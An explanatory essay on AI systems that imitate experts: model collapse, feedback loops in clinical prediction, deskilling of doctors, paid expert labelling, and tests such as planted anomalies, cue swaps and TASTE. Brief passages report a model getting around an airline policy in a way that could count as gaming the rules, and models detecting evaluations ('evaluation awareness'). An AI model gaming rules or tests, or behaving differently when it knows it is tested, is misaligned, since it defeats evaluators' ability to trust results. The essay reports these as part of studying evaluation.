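The most reliable way to fix a known, simple error is to correct it directly. *GitChameleon 2.0* describes a tool that lets a model write code as usual, then uses a list to replace deprecated calls, and reports that it fixes a high proportion of them. This is a return to hand-written rules, which people have to keep current, as DEC had to with XCON. It also works poorly when the right replacement depends on the case. A hospital could remove a race multiplier from every kidney function estimate, but it couldn't replace one cancer drug with another for every patient.

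Once people have agreed on a revision, a model that copies experts may be easier to change than a profession. A hospital that corrects its model changes the advice to every doctor at once, while persuading hundreds of doctors to drop a habit can take years. But someone first has to recognize that the old practice is wrong, and a hospital whose doctors usually follow the model may be slow to find out. The hospital could record which decisions doctors made without the model's advice and compare the patients' results. If enough doctors were still deciding for themselves, this would provide some evidence about the practice that didn't depend on the model.

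## What happens when fresh expert decisions run short?

A hospital can compare its model's advice with doctors' unaided decisions only while doctors still make some decisions without the model. A model that imitates experts also needs fresh expert decisions to keep up with change and to learn about cases that were rare in its original training data. For example, if one tuna in 1,000 has a particular flaw, 4,000 tuna photographs will contain only about four examples of it.

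*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* gives a sense of how much fresh decisions help a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. A version trained on records from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years, while a version updated with newer records every six months averaged 0.893. Updating it every three months did no better. The gain was modest, but the new labels took no extra work because doctors had to decide whom to admit anyway. If doctors started admitting whomever the model picked, those labels would add little to what the model had already learned.

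A system that successfully copies experts reduces its own supply of new expert decisions. Suppose a fish plant lets its app grade 95 of every 100 fish and sends the other five to human graders. The plant now collects expert grades at a twentieth of the old rate, and its graders get a twentieth of the practice. If they see the app's grade before giving their own, some of the grades recorded as theirs will just repeat the app's.

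### Why rare cases disappear first

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before, and called the result model collapse. The models lose rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse their output has narrowed until it barely resembles the original data.

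Rare cases can disappear by chance even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a plant has records of 100 fish, one of which has a rare flaw:

1. The first model learns that 1 percent of fish have the flaw. It generates 100 new records at random, each with a 1 percent chance of including the flaw.
2. The chance that none of the new records includes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a second model trained only on these records will give the flaw a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back.
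3. Otherwise, the new records contain one flawed fish, or perhaps two or three. The second model learns this new frequency and generates another 100 records, so the flaw could disappear again.

The flaw has disappeared about 53 percent of the time after two rounds, and more than 80 percent of the time after ten. A flaw that started in five of the 100 records has only a 0.6 percent chance of disappearing in the first round. But the process ends only when all the records are alike, and Shumailov and colleagues showed that a case with starting frequency q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. That probability is 99 percent for the first flaw and 95 percent for the second.

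In recursive training, words can take a long time to disappear if the original dataset is large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that the number of rounds it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text.

In this example, the models generate the fish as well as the grades. A real plant would keep photographing real fish, including flawed ones, but the experts' judgment of them could disappear even faster. Suppose graders reject 40 percent of fish with a certain faint mark, for reasons the photographs don't show. An app that always gives the most probable grade will accept every fish with the mark, so a second app trained on the first one's grades will have no examples of these fish being rejected.

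Models also make mistakes in learning, which add to the losses from chance. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. The later models were worse at predicting the real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with more about churches, but the fifth generation produced text about translation into more than 100 languages. When each round of training included a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

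Medical records are at particular risk because AI now drafts some of them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model on 216,307 radiology reports, then trained four more generations, each only on its predecessor's reports. The reports' vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and none of the last generation's reports in a sample mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture. The vocabulary of a larger model trained on notes about glaucoma patients more than tripled, but many of the new words were irrelevant, and terms for telling types of glaucoma apart became 78.5 percent less common.

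These experiments are a worst case, since no doctor corrected the reports and no real reports entered the data after the first round. Generating more records didn't prevent the collapse, but He and colleagues found that mixing in real records and filtering the generated ones for quality preserved much more variety.

### Does keeping the original data solve the problem?

Developers usually keep their old data, as Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when each model's output replaced the previous training data, but did as well as before or better when the researchers added the output to all the earlier data.

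They also proved a version of this for linear models. If c is the first model's error and n is the number of models trained so far, the average errors are:

replacing the data: c × n

keeping all the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The tenth model's error is 10c if each new batch of data replaces the last, but only about 1.55c if the batches accumulate, and then no later model's error reaches 1.65c. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the accumulated data, so its errors matter less.

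Rare details may still be lost. In a test of face-generating models, quality fell slowly even though the original photographs stayed in the training data. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on a growing mixture of real and generated data can do worse than one trained on real data alone.

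The proof assumes that the truth the models are trained to learn never changes. If customers start to prefer leaner tuna after a plant's last grader retires, keeping the old grades will prevent collapse, but the app will still grade by an outdated standard. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left it to future work to study the effect of adding new real data.

### When a useful model spoils its own data

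Records of real patients can be poor training data for a new model if an earlier model changed how doctors treated those patients. Suppose 40 of every 100 intensive care patients with a certain sign would die under ordinary care. A model learns this and alerts doctors, who save 30 of the 40. The new records contain only ten deaths per 100 patients with the sign, so a model trained on them will underestimate the danger under ordinary care.

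Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, so it raised more false alarms.

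One model can also spoil another's data. When the simulated hospital was already using a model for kidney injury, a new model for predicting deaths lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When the hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. These losses depend on the simulation's assumptions about how doctors respond to warnings, so they could be larger or smaller in a real hospital.

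This also makes it harder to check a model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated doctors who acted on a model's warnings and prevented some of the predicted harm. The model appeared less accurate the more often doctors acted and the better their treatments worked, although its real accuracy hadn't changed. A hospital that relied on the apparent accuracy might stop using a model because its warnings were helping doctors prevent harm.

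In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommended that health systems track which patients a model's predictions had affected. Developers could then treat those patients' records differently. But if nearly every patient's care involves a model, few unaffected records will be left for comparison.

### Do experts lose the skill?

If experts come to rely on a model, even the decisions they make without it may get worse. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Once the centers had the system, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those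 done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop was real, a model trained to copy the later examinations would learn to miss growths that the same doctors used to find.

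This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients could still differ in other ways. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

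A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

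| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly from the first phase to the last. But the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24 percent or risen by as much as 12 percent.

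Both studies might be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall, but ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss.

There is the least evidence about people who learn with AI from the start, though the future supply of experts depends on them. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

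### Buying expertise by the hour

AI developers now pay for much of the expert work they need. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes this work at the company Mercor. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed it afterward. Mercor, founded in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

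The business is growing fast. Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most experts probably earn much less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents in early December 2026 ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform.

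Developers can pay experts for information that old records lack. Experts can answer questions about rare cases or recent changes, or correct a model's mistakes, as DAgger requires. But a checklist written by an expert contains only what the expert can put into words, so it has the same limit as Feigenbaum's interviews. Experts who also compare or correct answers may convey more.

Paying for existing skills doesn't produce new experts, either. One Mercor recruit, whom the feature calls Katya, worked as a freelance journalist and then in content marketing, until AI took over much of that work. Mercor hired her to write model answers, and her first project ended within days. She learned to write in jobs that future recruits may not be able to get.

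### What can replace an expert?

In programming and mathematics, automatic checks can replace much of the expert's work, and developers need people mainly to choose the problems and decide what counts as a solution. No comparable test can tell whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so developers pay experts to write checklists.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how unevenly tests cover other work. In 208 of 923 occupations, at least one task had five or more test questions across 29 public benchmarks. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells tests, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. Benchmarks may also depend on experts' answers.

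Simulation can replace expert demonstrations when developers know the rules of a task well enough to program them, as in board games and, to a lesser extent, flying and robot control. A flight simulator can produce as many engine failures as a trainee pilot or model needs, but only of the kinds its designers thought to include. EconoTimes' *Mercor's $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that Mercor will spend some of its new funding on simulated settings where AI agents can practice professional work. In a simulated law office, someone who knows the law would still have to decide how a judge should respond to an argument.

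Learning from outcomes suits tasks where the right answer soon becomes known. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* tested models that predict whether bacteria will resist a drug. Their accuracy fell within 6 to 12 months, possibly because the bacteria had changed. But a laboratory can test the same bacteria and get the answer about 24 hours later, so the models could keep learning without an expert's opinion. The paper suggests retraining them twice a year as a practical compromise.

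The laboratory result is a much more reliable guide to whether a prediction was right than the patient's survival, because the doctor's choice of drug affects survival but not the laboratory result. Outcomes are also a poor substitute for fresh expert decisions when they take years to appear, as in much of cancer care, or when a decision prevents anyone from observing them, as when an employer rejects an applicant and never finds out how well that person would have done the job. A fish plant is in a better position because it can have people taste a random sample of its fish, including some that the app graded poorly.

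In much of medicine and law, these substitutes can do only part of the job, so some experts will have to keep practicing without AI. But doctors can miss more when they work unaided. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without it. At those rates, about eight fewer patients would have an adenoma found for every 100 whom doctors examine unaided to maintain their skills. Unaided practice also might not be enough to maintain those skills. The Polish doctors performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell.

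Asking experts to record their own judgment before they see the model's would give up less. A radiologist could read an X-ray unaided and then check the AI's report, so the patient would still benefit from both. The hospital would get a decision the model hadn't influenced, and the radiologist would get some practice. But this would take more of the radiologist's time, and hospitals often buy AI to save that time.

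## Which tests separate captured competence from surface imitation?

To test whether a copy has captured its graders' competence, a fish plant will probably start by counting how often the copy is right. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 cases are anomalies, for which the usual answer is wrong. One copy is right on 97 percent of routine cases and no anomalies, while another is right on 95 percent of each kind.

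| | Routine cases right (of 980) | Anomalies right (of 20) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 951 | 0 | 95.1% |
| Second copy | 931 | 19 | 95.0% |

A buyer who looked only at the overall score would choose the first copy. It makes 20 fewer mistakes on routine cases but 19 more on anomalies, so the second copy is better if missing an anomaly is even slightly worse than misjudging an ordinary fish. Testing both copies on more cases wouldn't make the overall score a better guide, because their overall accuracy really is almost the same.

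The plant therefore has to score the anomalies separately. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in tests of AI models' knowledge of hazardous biology. Many of the tasks no longer distinguish between models, but some of the difficult ones still do.

### How many anomalies are enough?

A copy that gets 5 percent of anomalies wrong has about a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting 60 in a row right, so 60 anomalies without a failure are fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5 percent. If 2 percent of cases are anomalies, the plant will need about 3,000 cases to find 60 of them. Similar evidence for a failure rate below 1 percent would require about 300 anomalies without a failure, or 15,000 cases.

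A good copy that gets only 2 percent of anomalies wrong has about a 30 percent chance of passing this test, because it must handle all 60 anomalies without a mistake. If the plant allowed one mistake, it would need 93 anomalies for the same assurance, and the good copy would still pass only about 44 percent of the time.

The plant could find anomalies faster by searching its old records or asking graders about their strangest fish. But 60 photographs of the same flaw are closer to one test than to 60, and the calculation applies only to anomalies like those in the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its safety tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

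### Let the copy act

If each decision affects the next, the test has to make the copy do the whole job by itself, preferably in a simulator. This exposes compounding errors. It also exposes shortcuts like the brake light, which seem harmless when the copy only predicts what a driver did in a recording.

Each test run counts as one result, no matter how many decisions it contains. To support the claim that fewer than 5 percent of its flights end in a crash, a system that imitates a pilot would have to complete about 60 flights without crashing. Even then, the flights may have been too easy, because most flights are uneventful and a simulator includes only the emergencies its designers thought of.

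Long runs are also hard to score, because a copy may succeed in a way the tester didn't expect. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* discusses a customer-service test in which Anthropic's model was scored as failing because it found an unanticipated way around an airline's policy to help a customer. Anthropic called this creative problem solving but acknowledged that in other contexts the same behavior could count as gaming the rules, so someone who knows the job has to decide which it was.

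Testing a copy on real work avoids some of a simulator's limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Change one cue at a time

An imitator can perform well for a long time while relying on a shortcut that happens to work. A tester can check for this by changing one cue and keeping everything else the same. For a tuna-grading app, the tester might first change the fat in the flesh, which should affect the grade, and then the table under the fish, which shouldn't. The app has to pass both tests, because an app that gives every fish the same grade would pass the table test, and one that reacts to every change would pass the fat test.

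Swapping the side markers on chest X-rays was a test of this kind that changed an irrelevant cue. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues changed something relevant by replacing the right answer to 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A model that works through the case should find that none of the remaining options fits, while one that has learned to connect familiar symptoms with a familiar answer may pick whichever option looks closest. Every model tested became less accurate, by 9 to 38 percentage points, and the models trained to reason at length before answering lost the least.

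Those models are now old. Newer ones did well in Young and Matthews's study of pain treatment, which tested whether an irrelevant cue, the patient's stated race or sex, changed their answers.

This kind of test rules out only the shortcuts that the tester thinks of. Editing the picture can also create something that never occurs in nature, such as fatty flesh with the color of lean flesh, and the copy may then fail because the picture is strange. The tester also has to know which cues should matter, and experts are sometimes wrong about this.

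### Add cases that don't fit

A copy can only show that it has detected an anomaly if it has some way to report one, such as sending a fish to a person instead of grading it. The tester can then mix a few bluefin into a batch of yellowfin, or attach the wrong paperwork to a fish, and count how many of these cases the copy flags.

The tester also has to count false alarms, since a copy that flags everything will catch every anomaly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 fish are anomalies, and a copy flags 19 of them along with 5 percent of the routine fish. A person then has to check 68 fish, 49 of which are routine. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long a grader takes to check a fish and how serious a missed anomaly is.

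Testers should give separate scores for noticing an anomaly and for handling it. A copy that only notices anomalies is enough while an expert is available to take those cases, but a plant whose graders have all left needs one that can also work out what to do.

Planted anomalies are limited to those somebody has already thought of, and they may look planted. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI advises readers to interpret its results alongside its findings about this "evaluation awareness". A tester can reduce the problem by inserting real anomalies from old records into the copy's ordinary work.

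### Change the rule

Suppose a plant announces that its customers now prefer leaner tuna. An app that accepts only photographs can't read the announcement, so the plant knows without a test that the app will need retraining. A language model can read the new rule and try to apply it. Its test should include both fish that the rule affects and fish that it doesn't, because the model could ignore the rule or apply it too widely.

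A copy that passes can follow a revision, but it may not notice when one is needed. To test that, the plant could give the copy several months of customer ratings in which fatty fish scored poorly, without announcing a revision. A grader who saw those ratings would start to question the standard, and the copy should too.

Some tests don't state any rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, human and AI players have to work out how each game works by trying things. At launch, every leading model the ARC Prize Foundation tested scored below 1 percent, R&D World reports, although people could solve every game. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 percent and used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels it completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won.

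A language model can therefore adapt to unfamiliar rules, at least in small games. But GPT-6 Astra learned from rewards as well as from human text, so its score doesn't show how much imitation contributed. The score also depended on software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that fails such a test may have failed only because it lost track of what it worked out earlier.

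### Teach it something new

A copy that has learned to judge fat should be able to use that ability in a job nobody trained it for. Vafa and colleagues, who ran the orbit experiment, turned this idea into a general test. For a tuna app it would go like this:

1. Sort the fish by the property that the copy is supposed to understand, such as ten levels of fat.
2. Give each level a made-up label, X or Y, at random.
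3. Retrain the copy on a few labeled fish and let it label the rest.
4. Start again from the original copy with new random labels, and repeat many times.

If the copy sorts fish by fat, it will always give two equally fatty fish the same label, even if one is on steel and the other on wood, and it will often give different labels to two fish with different fat levels. A copy that labels every fish X passes the first part of the test but fails the second.

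The labels are meaningless, so the copy can't have memorized them. How it generalizes from so few examples shows which similarities it relies on. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on this test also did better when retrained for other tasks that depended on the same property.

Retraining can erase the copy's knowledge, as Internò and colleagues think happened to the orbit model. Researchers can avoid this by looking for the property in the copy's internal numbers instead. They also have to change those numbers and check that the copy's behavior changes to match, as Kenneth Li's team did with the Othello board.

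An intervention like this can rule out that the copy holds the knowledge but never uses it. It can mislead if the edit puts the network into a state that no real photograph would produce. It also requires researchers to know what they are looking for, which is harder with tuna grading than with Othello, because Othello has a short set of written rules and nobody has written down everything a tuna grader knows.

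### When style hides missing knowledge

Asking people which answers they prefer takes less work than these tests, but the results can be badly misleading. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained small, freely available language models on ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 percent of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

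The researchers also tested the models on factual questions, knowledge exams and programming. Imitating ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks didn't improve the models' scores on any of these tests, and sometimes lowered them. The table shows the percentage of factual questions that two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model answered correctly. ChatGPT answered 31 percent correctly.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
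|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training, it did so in 81 percent, about as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, an imitator answered a technical question with an opening summary and a list of differences, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. A crowd worker without technical training could easily miss the error.

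Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, because its ratings showed the same pattern as the crowd workers'. Cho's team found a similar split in tutoring, where guidance drawn from experts' replies improved novices' tone more clearly than the usefulness of what they said. Ratings are more informative when the raters know the subject and have time to check the answers.

In the last column of the table, however, training on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test closed much of the gap with ChatGPT, so imitation can transfer a narrow ability. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would require either vastly more data or a stronger starting model.

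Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is a form of distillation. In these experiments, starting from a larger model improved the imitators more than adding imitation data did. Developers today can start from much stronger models than LLaMA. The failures of small imitators in 2023 are therefore weak evidence about what distillation can achieve now, but they are still a good reason not to trust a copy just because it sounds like the original.

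### Defining a concept and using it

Exams are harder to pass on style alone, but they were designed for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this makes them less reliable for testing models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal whether someone has grasped it. For example, a person who wrongly thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it might answer all those questions correctly and still not understand it.

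A model shows "Potemkin understanding" when it can explain a concept but fails to apply it. The term refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then failed to follow it when completing a poem. When asked, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme.

To measure how common such failures are, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it:

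- **Classifying:** deciding whether something is an example of the concept. The models were wrong about 28 percent of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time.
- **Generating:** producing an example that meets certain conditions. They failed 40 percent of the time.
- **Editing:** changing something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one. They failed 40 percent of the time here too.

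The paper reports a classification result of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. Readers who think this means the models misclassified most of the examples will greatly underestimate the models' performance.

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which is doubtful for some of their tasks. Many people could explain that a Shakespearean sonnet needs 14 lines of iambic pentameter and then write a line that doesn't scan. Without people's scores on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is peculiar to models. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

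Still, the study is a good reason not to accept a correct explanation as proof of skill. Conversely, experts often have skills they can't explain, like the fire commanders who knew when to leave a building but couldn't say how they knew. A tester should therefore ask a copy both to explain the job and to do it.

### Matching experts' taste in research

Tests of whether AI models can judge research face all these difficulties. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured how often models agree with AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers independently rated them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

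At first, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. A model trained to imitate those early judgments would have learned little that another researcher would endorse. Some disagreements were substantive, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. But in 17 percent of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

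The final test used 92 pairs that a researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion, and whose scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Because the test was so small, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The pairs also aren't fully independent, because they come from only 50 proposals.

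Swapping the order of two proposals, which should be irrelevant, changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. The models also struggled to follow an instruction not to focus on how well each proposal answered the question it was written for. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' written justifications suggested that this had driven their choice 42 percent of the time. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

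Giving the models examples of the researchers' past choices helped only some models. Their justifications suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a researcher liked, then looked for those techniques. If the justifications are accurate, this is surface imitation. It might raise a model's score, but it would fail on a bad proposal that used one of the researcher's favorite techniques.

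The comparison with people may not have been fair. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Another pointed out that only the people could discuss their views. Fable 5's score did rise from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer. But general ability isn't enough to do well on this test, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

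TASTE is also an agreement test, so it can't show who was right when a model and the researchers disagreed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research skill by results instead. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the findings, while the same AI assistant wrote the code for both. The score depended on how much computing the model or expert needed to reach a given result. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing, though the margin of error is wide.

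Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead on TasteVal. Mowshowitz suspects that TasteVal mostly measures experimental design and that some of its content may have leaked to the model. Together, the two tests suggest that the best models can be better than experts at investigating a problem but worse at predicting which proposals experts would prefer. TasteVal can't show whether the models would choose worse problems, because it gives every researcher the problem to work on.

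### Give experts the same tests

One objection to altered tests is that experts fail them too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths in lung scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical growth, into the last set of scans. Twenty radiologists didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked right at it. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right would also have failed a test with an irrelevant cue.

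If a copy fails a test that practicing experts also fail, the failure doesn't show that it lacks something the experts have. So experts should take every test that the copy takes, with the same information and time. The fairest comparison is how much each one's accuracy drops when the test changes. Suppose doctors lose 10 percentage points on the altered medical questions and a model loses 38. The awkwardness of the new questions probably explains some of the model's loss, but not most of it.

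The radiologists missed the gorilla partly because they were looking for small growths, and a gorilla has no medical meaning. A better test would use a finding that matters to radiologists, such as a fracture on a scan ordered for another reason. Experts may also disagree about what counts as an anomaly, so it helps to have several of them judge each case separately and then discuss it, as in TASTE.

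Even a copy that does as well as the average expert may be a poor replacement for a group of them. Four of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla. If each radiologist has a one-in-six chance of noticing such a thing, independently of the others, at least one of ten will notice it about 84 percent of the time. Ten hospitals that use the same model may all miss it. An organization should compare the copy with its experts as a group, and check whether they miss the same cases.
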